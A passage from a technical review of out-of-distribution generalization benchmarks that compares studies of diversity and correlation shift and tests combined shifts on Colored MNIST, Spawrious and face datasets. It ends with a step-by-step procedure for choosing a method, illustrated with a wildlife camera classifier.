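| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 2 of 15 | −2.3 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 1 of 15 | −1.1 |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalization | 76.8% | 5 of 15 | 0.0 |
| Living17 | Attribute generalization | 27.7% | 7 of 15 | 0.0 |

The largest gain is on CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays with no marked spurious correlation. There is almost no gain on MetaShift, whose only shift is a spurious correlation. This isn't conclusive, because MetaShift is only one dataset and standard training already does well on it, which leaves less room for improvement. But the clearest division in these results may be between datasets with and without a rare class, a kind of shift that OoD-Bench leaves out.

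The seven apparent successes on Living17 need some caution too. Three methods that weight examples by class frequency score exactly the same as standard training, so the classes seem to be equally common. Drawing examples equally from each class should therefore change very little, yet the method that does this scored 31.4%, 3.7 points higher than standard training. Differences this large can evidently arise on Living17 from chance or from the choice of settings.

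The study tests OoD-Bench's claim in only one direction. Methods that helped under spurious correlation or class imbalance mostly failed to help when an attribute value was new. The study can't show that methods which help with new attribute values fail in the other two settings, because no method did reliably well on new values, and the main comparison left out methods designed for unfamiliar styles, such as SagNet and RSC.

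### When benchmarks of the same kind disagree

The two-kind account also requires methods to perform consistently across benchmarks of the same kind. Bell and colleagues checked this by correlating worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for different benchmarks. Results on Waterbirds, which places pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds, correlated only mildly with results on CelebA, although both are standard tests of spurious correlation. Results on Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains the final classifier on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++.

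This weakens the case for dividing shifts into two kinds, because knowing the kind would do little to help a user choose a method. Someone who correctly identifies a spurious correlation in their data and picks the method that did best on Waterbirds could still end up with one of the worst methods for that data.

Defenders of the account have a good reply about NICO++. Yang and colleagues don't list it as having a spurious correlation; they list imbalance and missing attribute values. Bell and colleagues reach a similar result with a statistic they call $K$:

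$$K=\log\frac{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},\,M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y_{\text{worst}}\mid X_{\text{worst}},\,M_{\text{standard}})} .$$

Here $X_{\text{worst}}$ and $Y_{\text{worst}}$ are the inputs and labels of the worst group in the test data. The statistic compares how well two models predict those labels. One model has standard training, and the other is trained with extra weight on small groups, which penalises use of the spurious feature. A high $K$ means the spurious feature is a large part of the difficulty. $K$ is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++. The conflict between Waterbirds and NICO++ is therefore between different kinds of shift, as OoD-Bench would predict.

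Even the conflict may be partly an artefact. NICO++ has 60 classes and six contexts, which makes 360 groups, and some are very small. In the main results of *Change is Hard*, one method scored exactly 25.0% and two scored exactly 33.3% in all three repeats, which suggests that the worst group has only a handful of test images. DFR comes first on both Waterbirds and NICO++ in those results. Bell and colleagues took their example from different tables, in the appendix, so it depends on the setting.

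The weak agreement between Waterbirds and CelebA is harder to answer. Across the 16 distinct methods in the main results, including standard training, worst-group accuracies on these two datasets have a correlation of 0.34. The correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is 0.42. Without DFR, these correlations fall to 0.10 and −0.08. All four values are this report's own calculations. They are imprecise because there are so few methods, but they give no sign that agreement is stronger within a kind of shift than between kinds.

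Another possible reply is that the strength of a shift matters as well as its kind. Bell and colleagues found that most benchmarks they considered valid agreed more closely with benchmarks that had a similar $K$. To test whether this helps in choosing a method, they picked, for each of eight datasets, the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest $K$. Compared with always using the method with the best average over all benchmarks, this raised worst-group accuracy on six datasets and lowered it on two. $K$ therefore explains some of the disagreement, but the average gain was only about 0.3 points (own calculation), so it is not yet much use for choosing a method.

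$K$ also measures how easily a particular network can learn each feature, which the OoD-Bench formulas don't take into account. Two datasets can have the same correlation between background and label, and so the same correlation shift, even if the background is obvious in one and subtle in the other. If that difference affects how methods perform, no score calculated only from the distributions of features and labels will predict their ranking.

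OoD-Bench itself doesn't promise agreement within a kind. That protects it from contradiction but leaves the classification with less to predict.

Rankings can also change when the test protocol stays the same and only the task changes. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) compared nine methods, including standard training, on data that combines several inputs, such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks for 95 tasks, each with a held-out domain. The method MBCD had the best average on kitchen videos with sound, with 64.9% against 59.8% for standard training. On recordings of faulty motors it came last, with 69.1% against 69.9% for standard training. Dong and colleagues didn't measure which kinds of shift these tasks contain, so shift could still explain some of the change in ranking. But the datasets also differ in many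 other ways, which is a reason not to attribute every change in ranking to shift.

### What OoDBench+ adds

OoDBench+, the 2025 journal version with the revised formula for correlation shift, shares authors with the original study, so agreement between the two would be weaker evidence than agreement with an independent group's results. Dimitriadis and colleagues call its classification particularly useful, but their experiments cover only diversity shift, so they don't test whether success on one kind of shift carries over to the other.

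The new definition counts frequency shift as correlation shift. This fits poorly with the results of Yang and colleagues, who found that balancing the final classifier helped under spurious correlation but not under attribute imbalance. A high correlation score under the new definition could therefore come from either problem, though balancing helped with only one of them. For choosing a method, a separate measure of frequency shift would be more useful than a broader definition of correlation shift.

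### Large pretrained models

Large pretrained models complicate the question because their training data is so varied. Sketches may be missing from the three training domains of a PACS experiment, but a model pretrained on images from across the internet has probably already been trained on many sketches. The diversity shift between the PACS domains stays the same, even though the test domain is no longer new to the model.

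*Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports that Bayes-CAL, a method that adapts a large model pretrained on images and text, performs best under both kinds of shift. It beat all the methods in OoD-Bench by more than 20% on NICO and by around 10% on PACS, using the same selection rules as OoD-Bench for each dataset. It also performed best on VLCS and on CCD, another dataset with a strong spurious correlation.

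Bayes-CAL is a counterexample to any claim that no system can do well on both kinds of shift, but most of its lead over the OoD-Bench methods probably comes from pretraining. Those methods used the much smaller ResNet-18, which was not pretrained for the NICO experiments. Other ways of adapting the same kind of pretrained model are a fairer comparison, and Bayes-CAL beat those too, most clearly on CCD. One of them, CoOp, became less accurate on the CCD test as its training went on, which suggests that it was learning the spurious feature despite the model's pretraining.

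Jeon and colleagues also tested six large pretrained models without further training, including CLIP, which matches images with captions, and the now dated GPT-4o. They did well on simple datasets, even under shift, but much worse on complex real-world ones. Pretraining therefore seems to help under both kinds of shift only to the extent that it covered the subject. Yang and colleagues similarly found that worst-group accuracy on images rose with larger and more varied pretraining datasets.

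Large models can also carry an improvement from one spurious feature to another. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 124 spurious patterns on 15 models that answer questions about images, and found that even the best models often relied on them. Further training on synthetic examples made a model more accurate on patterns that were not in those examples. This is some of the best evidence for consistency within one kind of shift, since the same training helped with many different patterns. The benchmark contains only spurious correlations, though, so it doesn't show whether the training would also help with unfamiliar styles.

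Results for language models are less orderly. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, trained models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with between 2.7 and 32 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They tested each model on seven other datasets at several points during training. Accuracy on all the test sets tends to rise as a model learns the task, so they first removed this common trend. For each test set $d$ and checkpoint $t$, they predicted the accuracy $s_t^d$ from the accuracy on familiar data, $s_t^{\text{in}}$, and kept the remainder:

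$$e_t^d=s_t^d-f^d(s_t^{\text{in}}),\qquad \rho^{d_1,d_2}=\mathrm{corr}\big(e^{d_1},e^{d_2}\big).$$

A positive $\rho$ means that when a model does better than expected on one test set, it tends to do so on the other. Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern. For the same two test sets, $\rho$ could be positive for one model and negative for another.

If this held generally, it would be a problem for any classification of test sets, because the relation between two tests would depend on the model as well as on the shifts. But the study is weak evidence about OoD-Bench, because it follows single models through training instead of comparing training methods, and it doesn't sort the test sets by kind of shift. Many of the correlations may also be mostly noise. After training on 128 examples, all four OPT models scored between 46% and 53% on three of the seven test sets, where guessing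 scores 50%.

Tabular data offers even less guidance. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found the largest drop in performance on childhood lead data with a socioeconomic shift, a moderate drop on HELOC, where label frequencies change, and the smallest on voting data from new places. It tested each kind of shift on only one dataset, so the differences could equally be due to the datasets.

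### The studies side by side

| Study | Kinds of shift | Datasets and methods | Did results change between kinds? | Were they consistent within a kind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Diversity, correlation | 7 datasets, 15 methods and standard training | Yes, no method scored above zero on both | No, the winners on Colored MNIST did not clearly lead on CelebA or NICO |
| *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* | Spurious correlation, low-data drift, unseen data | 6 datasets, 19 methods | The best method changed, but some did well under all three | No, the best method varied by dataset |
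| Yang and colleagues | Spurious correlation, attribute imbalance, class imbalance, attribute generalization | 12 datasets, 20 methods | Yes, clear gains under only two kinds | Partly, with much smaller gains on MetaShift than on CelebA |
| Bell and colleagues | Mainly spurious correlation | 11 datasets, 22 methods | Not the question, though NICO++ probably differs in kind | Often not |
| Jeon and colleagues | Spurious correlation, low-data drift, unseen data and combinations | 8 datasets, 26 methods | Mostly no, gains tended to carry over | Large pretrained models did much worse on complex datasets |
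| *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning* | Diversity, correlation | 4 datasets, 1 new method against earlier ones | No, the new method won on both | Yes, for the new method |
| *Escaping the SpuriVerse* | Spurious correlation | 124 patterns, 15 models | Not tested | Yes, training carried over to new patterns |
| Boglioni and colleagues | Not sorted by kind | 8 datasets, 7 models | Not tested | Not tested, but no stable pattern between test sets |
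| Dong and colleagues | Held-out domains, not sorted by kind | 6 datasets, 9 methods | Not tested | Not tested, but rankings changed between tasks |

These nine studies are not fully independent. Jeon and colleagues took their three basic shifts from Wiles and colleagues, Bell and colleagues reanalysed accuracies from *Change is Hard*, and several of the studies use CelebA or Camelyon17. The methods they compare also differ widely, from a penalty added to standard training to a pretrained model that took millions of times more computation to train than a network for Colored MNIST.

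A more direct test of the claim would build both kinds of shift into the same photographs, with at least two versions of each shift. Every method would start from the same pretrained network and receive the same environment labels and selection rule. If $\bar r_{\text{within}}$ were then clearly higher than $\bar r_{\text{between}}$, the choice of dataset could not explain the difference.

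## Testing and choosing methods when both shifts occur together

Building both kinds of shift into the same images is also useful because real data often contains both. Kaur and colleagues give the example of satellite images, which change with the year and the region photographed. Jeon and colleagues describe iWildCam as a mixture too, since the test cameras are at new locations and the number of pictures varies greatly between species. A new location brings unfamiliar scenery and may also change which animals appear in front of which scenery.

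### Why separate tests can mislead

Suppose a model recognises an animal's outline with probability $r$ and is then always right. Otherwise it guesses from the background, which gives the right answer with probability $b$. Its accuracy is $r+(1-r)b$. With made-up values for $r$ and $b$, the four possible conditions look like this:

| | Background link as in training ($b=0.9$) | Background link reversed ($b=0.1$) |
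|---|---|---|
| Familiar appearance ($r=0.9$) | 99% | 91% |
| New appearance ($r=0.5$) | 95% | 55% |

The new appearance alone lowers the model's score by 4 points, and the reversed background alone lowers it by 8. When both shifts occur, the model scores 55%, well below the 87% expected from adding the two losses. The unfamiliar appearance makes the model rely on the background, which is now misleading.

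Write $a_{00}$ for the accuracy without any shift, $a_{10}$ and $a_{01}$ for the accuracies under each shift alone, and $a_{11}$ for the accuracy under both. The extra loss from the combination is

$$I=a_{10}+a_{01}-a_{00}-a_{11},$$

which is 32 points here. $I$ can also be negative. If a model relies entirely on a misleading background, an unfamiliar animal can hardly make it worse. The two separate results therefore don't determine the combined one, even in sign.

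Jeon and colleagues combined shifts in controlled datasets by, for example, tying each shape to one colour while leaving a background colour out of the training set. They found that combinations were usually harder than single shifts. But when one shift was much harder than the others, adding the easier ones usually made little difference.

### Rotation and colour in the same digits

Kaur and colleagues combined Colored MNIST with rotated digits, so the test environment changes both the colour's link to the label and the digit's angle. They also tested each change alone. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if the two separate drops in accuracy added up, measured from the 75% that a perfect shape rule achieves (own arithmetic).

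| Method | Colour only | Rotation only | Both | Both, if losses added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 30.9 ± 1.6 | 61.9 ± 0.5 | 25.2 ± 1.3 | 17.8 |
| IRM | 50.0 ± 0.1 | 61.2 ± 0.3 | 39.6 ± 6.7 | 36.2 |
| MMD | 29.7 ± 1.8 | 62.2 ± 0.5 | 24.1 ± 0.6 | 16.9 |
| Conditional MMD | 29.4 ± 0.2 | 62.3 ± 0.4 | 32.2 ± 7.0 | 16.7 |
| CACM | 70.4 ± 0.5 | 62.4 ± 0.4 | 54.1 ± 1.3 | 57.8 |

All five methods score within about a point of each other on rotation alone, so that test gives no reason to prefer any of them. Their scores differ by 30 points on the combined test.

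Adding rotation to the colour shift lowers accuracy by only 5.7 points for standard training but by 16.3 points for CACM. This makes sense if standard training relies mostly on colour, because turning a digit doesn't change its colour. CACM has learned to use shape, so it does worse when digits appear at unfamiliar angles. Fixing one weakness can thus expose another, and a developer who had tested only for misleading colours would have expected CACM to do much better than 54%.

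CACM, Kaur and colleagues' own method, imposes a different independence condition for each attribute, depending on how that attribute came to be related to the label. It scored 54.1% on the combined test, which beat the existing methods but is not far above guessing. It also requires recorded attributes and knowledge of each one's type of relation to the label, while the other methods in the table use only environment labels.

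A newer dataset gives finer control. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, built Rotated-Colored MNIST as a grid of environments. Rotation changes in steps of 45°, and the probability that colour disagrees with the label changes in steps of 0.1. Environment number $e$ has

$$\theta_e=45^\circ\left\lfloor \frac{e}{10}\right\rfloor,\qquad p_e=0.1\,(e \bmod 10),$$

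so the first ten environments contain upright digits with disagreement rates from 0 to 0.9, the next ten contain digits turned by 45°, and so on. As in Colored MNIST, a quarter of the labels are random flips. The test environment has upright digits and a disagreement rate of 0.5, which makes colour useless. The researchers trained on between 3 and 17 other environments while keeping the total number of images fixed.

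They compared CORAL, at five penalty weights, with their own method, MESSI. MESSI contains several small networks, called experts, and each expert aligns features mainly between the environments whose images it handles. The test accuracies, in per cent, include these:

| Training environments | CORAL, lightest penalty | CORAL, heaviest penalty | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
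| 5 | 50.8 | 50.8 | 57.1 |
| 7 | 68.5 | 60.0 | 74.0 |
| 9 | 72.0 | 64.9 | 75.3 |
| 17 | 69.4 | 59.8 | 73.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that aligning features across too many different environments throws away useful information. The larger decline under the heaviest penalty supports this. But they did not report results for standard training on this dataset, so we can't tell whether either method beats it.

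The sudden rise between five and seven environments may also have a simpler explanation. The paper describes random sampling, but the results look as if the environments were added in grid order. With three environments, five of the six settings scored exactly 50.79%, which would be odd if the sampled environments varied. In grid order, the first five environments have an average disagreement rate of 20%, so colour predicts the training labels better than shape does (80% against 75%). The first seven, excluding the test environment, have an average rate of 33%, so shape predicts the labels better. Rotated digits would then enter only after the ninth environment, where most of the accuracies peak, and would take up part of a fixed budget that had gone entirely to upright digits.

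Upright digits are not a new value in this grid, however the environments were chosen. The published test therefore mainly changes the link between colour and label, with rotation as a distraction in training. The same grid could support a proper combined test. One could train a network on angles of 0° and 45° with disagreement rates of 0.1 and 0.2, then test it on digits at 90°, on upright digits with a rate of 0.9, and on digits at 90° with a rate of 0.9. Adding a test on fresh images like those used in training would give all four accuracies needed for $I$.

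### Dog backgrounds and drawn faces

*Spawrious* contains 152,064 generated images of dogs, with breed as the label and background as the misleading feature. In the one-to-one version, each breed appears with one background in training. In the many-to-many version, a group of breeds appears with a group of backgrounds, and the pairings are swapped in the test set. Each version has three difficulty levels.

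Both versions test correlation shift. If background were the only non-core feature, and the links were perfect in training and fully broken in the test, each version would have a correlation shift of 1 and a diversity shift of 0 (our calculation). The formulas therefore don't distinguish the two versions, although the many-to-many version requires a model to ignore a more complicated pattern. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) notes that such patterns can occur in real settings.

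The difference matters for methods. Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026), in *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, tested several on the easy one-to-one version and the hard many-to-many version:

| Method | One-to-one easy, average | One-to-one easy, worst group | Many-to-many hard, average | Many-to-many hard, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 91.0 ± 1.1 | 84.1 ± 2.0 | 77.4 ± 2.4 | 54.9 ± 2.5 |
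| IRM | 93.0 ± 1.3 | 86.2 ± 3.1 | 64.7 ± 0.5 | 35.2 ± 2.3 |
| CORAL | 93.1 ± 1.6 | 86.4 ± 3.0 | 76.7 ± 3.5 | 53.7 ± 4.7 |
| DANN | 94.0 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 1.2 | 76.8 ± 4.8 | 55.4 ± 9.3 |
| eX2L | – | – | 82.2 ± 3.9 | 66.3 ± 8.7 |

IRM is slightly ahead of standard training on the first version and almost 13 points behind on the second. This is another case where benchmarks of the same kind give conflicting results, but the two versions differ in both difficulty and structure, so either could be the cause.

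eX2L, the new method, trains a second network to recognise the background, and penalises the main network for looking at the same parts of the picture. That requires a background label for every training image. It would also be hard to apply to a misleading feature that covers the same pixels as the object, though eX2L did well on Colored MNIST.

Neither version of Spawrious adds backgrounds that are absent from training. A combined test for photographs would need both.

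Face datasets come closer to this. For *Face4FairShifts*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 100,000 faces in four styles (photo, art, cartoon and sketch) and had annotators record 15 attributes, such as gender, age and glasses. The styles differ in appearance, as in PACS, and also in how the attributes are linked. The researchers measured a link as the ratio of how common a label is in one group to how common it is in another, and this ratio varied substantially between styles.

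They held out each style in turn. For gender, MBDG had the highest average accuracy at 85.3%, while standard training averaged 79.0%, IRM 77.6%, GroupDRO 55.8% and MMD 46.3%. For age, all six methods had accuracies between 88.0% and 90.2%, but most faces are not elderly, so a model can get a high accuracy by almost never predicting "elderly". The F1 score stays low if a model misses most members of the rare class, and it was 3.75 out of 100 for GroupDRO and 25.71 for standard training.

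The benchmark shows that some methods do badly when style and the correlations between attributes change together, but it can't show why, because both change with every new style. The photographs come from CelebA and most of the cartoons from a collection of cartoon characters, so the correlations come from the source datasets. The attribute labels make it possible to resample the faces so that age and gender have the same correlation in every style, which would isolate the effect of style.

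### Methods that claim to handle both

In the OoD-Bench comparison, no method scored above zero on both groups of datasets. Several later methods, all based on gradients, seem to do better. Gradients measure how a small change to the network's weights would change its error.

Fishr, which Ramé, Dancette and Cord introduced in 2021, penalises differences between training domains in how much the gradient varies from example to example. Colored MNIST shows why this can help. Suppose a classifier uses only colour, coded as +1 or −1, with weight $w$. With cross-entropy, the gradient for one image is $-\sigma(-w)$ if colour matches the label and $\sigma(w)$ if it doesn't, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. These two values always differ by 1, so the variance in environment $e$ is

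$$p_e(1-p_e),$$

where $p_e$ is the disagreement rate. For colour it is 0.09 in one training environment and 0.16 in the other, and for shape it is 0.19 in both (own arithmetic). The penalty therefore falls on colour. Like IRM and VREx, though, Fishr does not penalise a texture that is equally reliable in all the training domains.

Hessian alignment, proposed by Hemati and colleagues in 2023, matches the gradients of the final classifier and its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, across environments. In the example above, the Hessian is $\sigma(w)\sigma(-w)$ in every environment because it doesn't depend on the labels, so matching it can't detect that colour is unreliable. The average gradient, $p_e-\sigma(-w)$, does differ between environments. The Hessian part responds instead to changes in the features themselves, much as CORAL does. The method could therefore plausibly respond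 to both kinds of shift, but this doesn't show how well it works. The comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues and in the POGM paper leave it out, so it has no results that are directly comparable with those of Fishr and POGM.

*Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces POGM. In each round, POGM briefly trains a copy of the network on every domain and records how the weights change. The average of these changes approximates standard training. POGM then adds a second change, weighted towards the domains that agree least with the average, and limits its size to keep the result close to standard training.

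Do and colleagues report these accuracies, in per cent, with data from the test domain used to select the models:

| Dataset | Standard training | Fishr | POGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 57.8 ± 0.2 | 68.8 ± 1.4 | 66.3 ± 1.2 |
| VLCS | 77.6 ± 0.3 | 78.2 ± 0.2 | 82.0 ± 0.1 |
| PACS | 86.7 ± 0.3 | 86.9 ± 0.2 | 88.4 ± 0.5 |
| Office-Home | 66.4 ± 0.5 | 68.2 ± 0.2 | 70.0 ± 0.3 |
| Terra Incognita | 53.0 ± 0.3 | 53.6 ± 0.4 | 54.8 ± 0.5 |
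| DomainNet | 41.3 ± 0.1 | 41.8 ± 0.2 | 42.6 ± 0.2 |

Under the OoD-Bench scoring rule, three of the 17 methods in the table (Fishr, POGM and MADG) would have positive totals on both Colored MNIST and the photograph and drawing datasets (own arithmetic). Taken literally, this means one method can be good at both kinds of shift, which was an open question, but the result depends heavily on the selection rule.

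The Colored MNIST figures are averages over three splits, and colour is misleading in only one. If accuracy on the other two is near the 73% that standard training reaches there, accuracy on the misleading split must be about 27% for standard training, 60% for Fishr and 53% for POGM (own arithmetic). POGM may have learned little more than to ignore colour. This would fit its design, because its domain weights, like GroupDRO's, are never negative, so reweighting alone can't make shape a better predictor than colour.

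POGM's advantage on Colored MNIST disappears when models are selected on training-domain data instead of test-domain data. It scored between 50.4% and 51.7% in all the settings that Do and colleagues tried, compared with 52.0% for standard training in DomainBed. On PACS it scored between 82.8% and 86.5%, compared with 85.7% for standard training. These runs varied one setting at a time and may not show POGM at its best. The table above may also compare networks of different sizes. The paper's appendix specifies ResNet-18 for VLCS, PACS and Office-Home, but the figures for standard training look like DomainBed's results with the larger ResNet-50.

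Nguyen and colleagues list Fishr's results on real images, with selection on training-domain data. Fishr beats standard training by 1.7 points on PACS and 2.0 on Office-Home, but by only 0.2 on Terra Incognita and 0.1 on DomainNet. This makes Fishr the better candidate, with small gains on drawings and photographs under a realistic selection rule and a large gain on coloured digits under an unrealistic one. Neither method's results include a natural photograph dataset with a known correlation shift or a test that combines both shifts. How to choose a method for both shifts without test-domain data remains an open question.

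### Choosing a method

Practitioners don't have a method that reliably handles both shifts, so they have to find out which shifts matter for their task. The following procedure applies the evidence.

1. **List the features that are likely to change.** People who know how the data was collected should do this, since an environment classifier needs data from the new conditions.
2. **Ask two questions about each feature.** Will it take values that are absent from training? Will familiar values go with different labels? *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* gives a reason for this split. The joint distribution of an attribute $a$ and a label $y$ is $p(a)\,p(y\mid a)$, so any change to the pair must change one of these terms. New values belong to the first term, together with familiar values that become rarer or more common.
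3. **Check what the available data can reveal.** Count the examples for every combination of feature value, label and environment. If a link varies between environments, methods such as IRM and Fishr have something to work with. If it is the same everywhere, the training data cannot show whether it will last. For new values, holding out an existing value gives a rough substitute.
4. **Build the tests.** Use at least two for each kind of shift, one that combines them, and one with no shift. Run all of them on the same trained networks so that the losses are comparable.
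5. **Fix the selection rule in advance.** Choose settings on training data or on a separate validation shift, and leave the final tests alone until the end.
6. **Keep standard training unless another method's gain exceeds seed noise.** With $R$ paired repeats, an average gain of $\bar d$ and a standard deviation of $s_d$, a reasonable rule is to switch only if

$$\bar d-t\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt R}>0 .$$

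For five repeats and a one-sided 95% limit, $t$ is 2.13. Gains of 1.2, 0.4, 2.1, −0.3 and 1.6 points have an average of 1.0 and a lower limit of 0.1, so the method just passes. If someone tries ten methods, the best will often pass by luck, so it should have to pass again with new seeds. If a method passes one test but clearly loses on another, the choice depends on which shift is more likely or more harmful.

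### Moving an animal classifier to new camera sites

Suppose a nature reserve has labelled pictures of deer, foxes and badgers from 20 cameras, and wants to use a classifier at new sites. Its list might look like this:

| Feature | New values? | Changed link to species? | What the existing pictures can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Yes, at every site | Possibly, if foxes live near buildings instead of in woods | The effect of new scenery, by holding out whole cameras |
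| Daylight or infrared | No, but the shares may change | Possibly, if deer are more active at night near people | Both effects, if every species has both kinds of picture |
| Camera model | Yes, if the reserve buys new equipment | Probably not | The effect of a new model, if at least two are in use |

The share of each species will probably change too. That is a label shift, so the reserve should report accuracy for each species instead of an average dominated by the most common one.

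For diversity shift, the reserve can hold out several cameras in one test and a camera model in another. For correlation shift, it can select training pictures so that deer appear mostly by day and foxes mostly at night, then reverse this pattern in the test. A second version can use woodland and open ground instead of day and night. The combined test uses pictures from the held-out cameras, with the day-and-night pattern reversed. In the tests of new cameras alone, each species should have the same share of night pictures as in training, or the tests will include both shifts.

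Good evidence supports holding out whole cameras. On iWildCam, Nguyen and colleagues measured macro F1, which gives every species equal weight, for three related methods. All three scored 18 to 21 points lower on pictures from unseen cameras than on new pictures from familiar cameras. One held-out site is not enough, because scores for standard training on Terra Incognita ranged from 37.6% to 57.9% depending on the location.

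The reserve could then compare standard training with a different pretrained network, stronger augmentation and perhaps one specialised method. Higher accuracy on drawings is a poor reason to choose a network for this task. In Nguyen and colleagues' table, replacing ResNet-50 with a small vision transformer raised the accuracy of standard training on PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet, but lowered it from 47.2% to 42.0% on Terra Incognita.

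Suppose standard training does well at held-out cameras and copes with the reversed day-and-night link, but fails when both occur. Unfamiliar scenery probably makes the animals harder to recognise, so the network relies more on the lighting. Adding night pictures of deer and day pictures of foxes would make lighting a weaker clue to the species, and adding pictures from more sites would reduce the network's need for that clue. If only the reversed link causes failures, retraining the final classifier on balanced data is an easier first attempt.

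Some of these choices have much better support than others:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Holding out whole cameras, and several of them | Evidence from iWildCam and Terra Incognita |
| Using more than one test per kind of shift | Evidence that one is too few, but judgment that two are enough |
| Deciding which features will change | Judgment, helped by local knowledge |
| Reversing the day-and-night link | Judgment, since the real change may be weaker or different |
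| Adding a combined test | Evidence from digits and controlled datasets, with little from natural photographs |
| Keeping standard training as the default | Evidence from several large comparisons |
| Setting the limit at 95% | Judgment |

A few hundred labelled pictures from the first new site would replace much of that judgment. With 400 independent pictures and an accuracy near 80%, the margin of error is about four percentage points (own arithmetic). Cameras often take several pictures of the same animal within seconds, so the reserve should count visits instead of pictures toward the 400. It should also keep the labelled pictures out of training until it has chosen a method.
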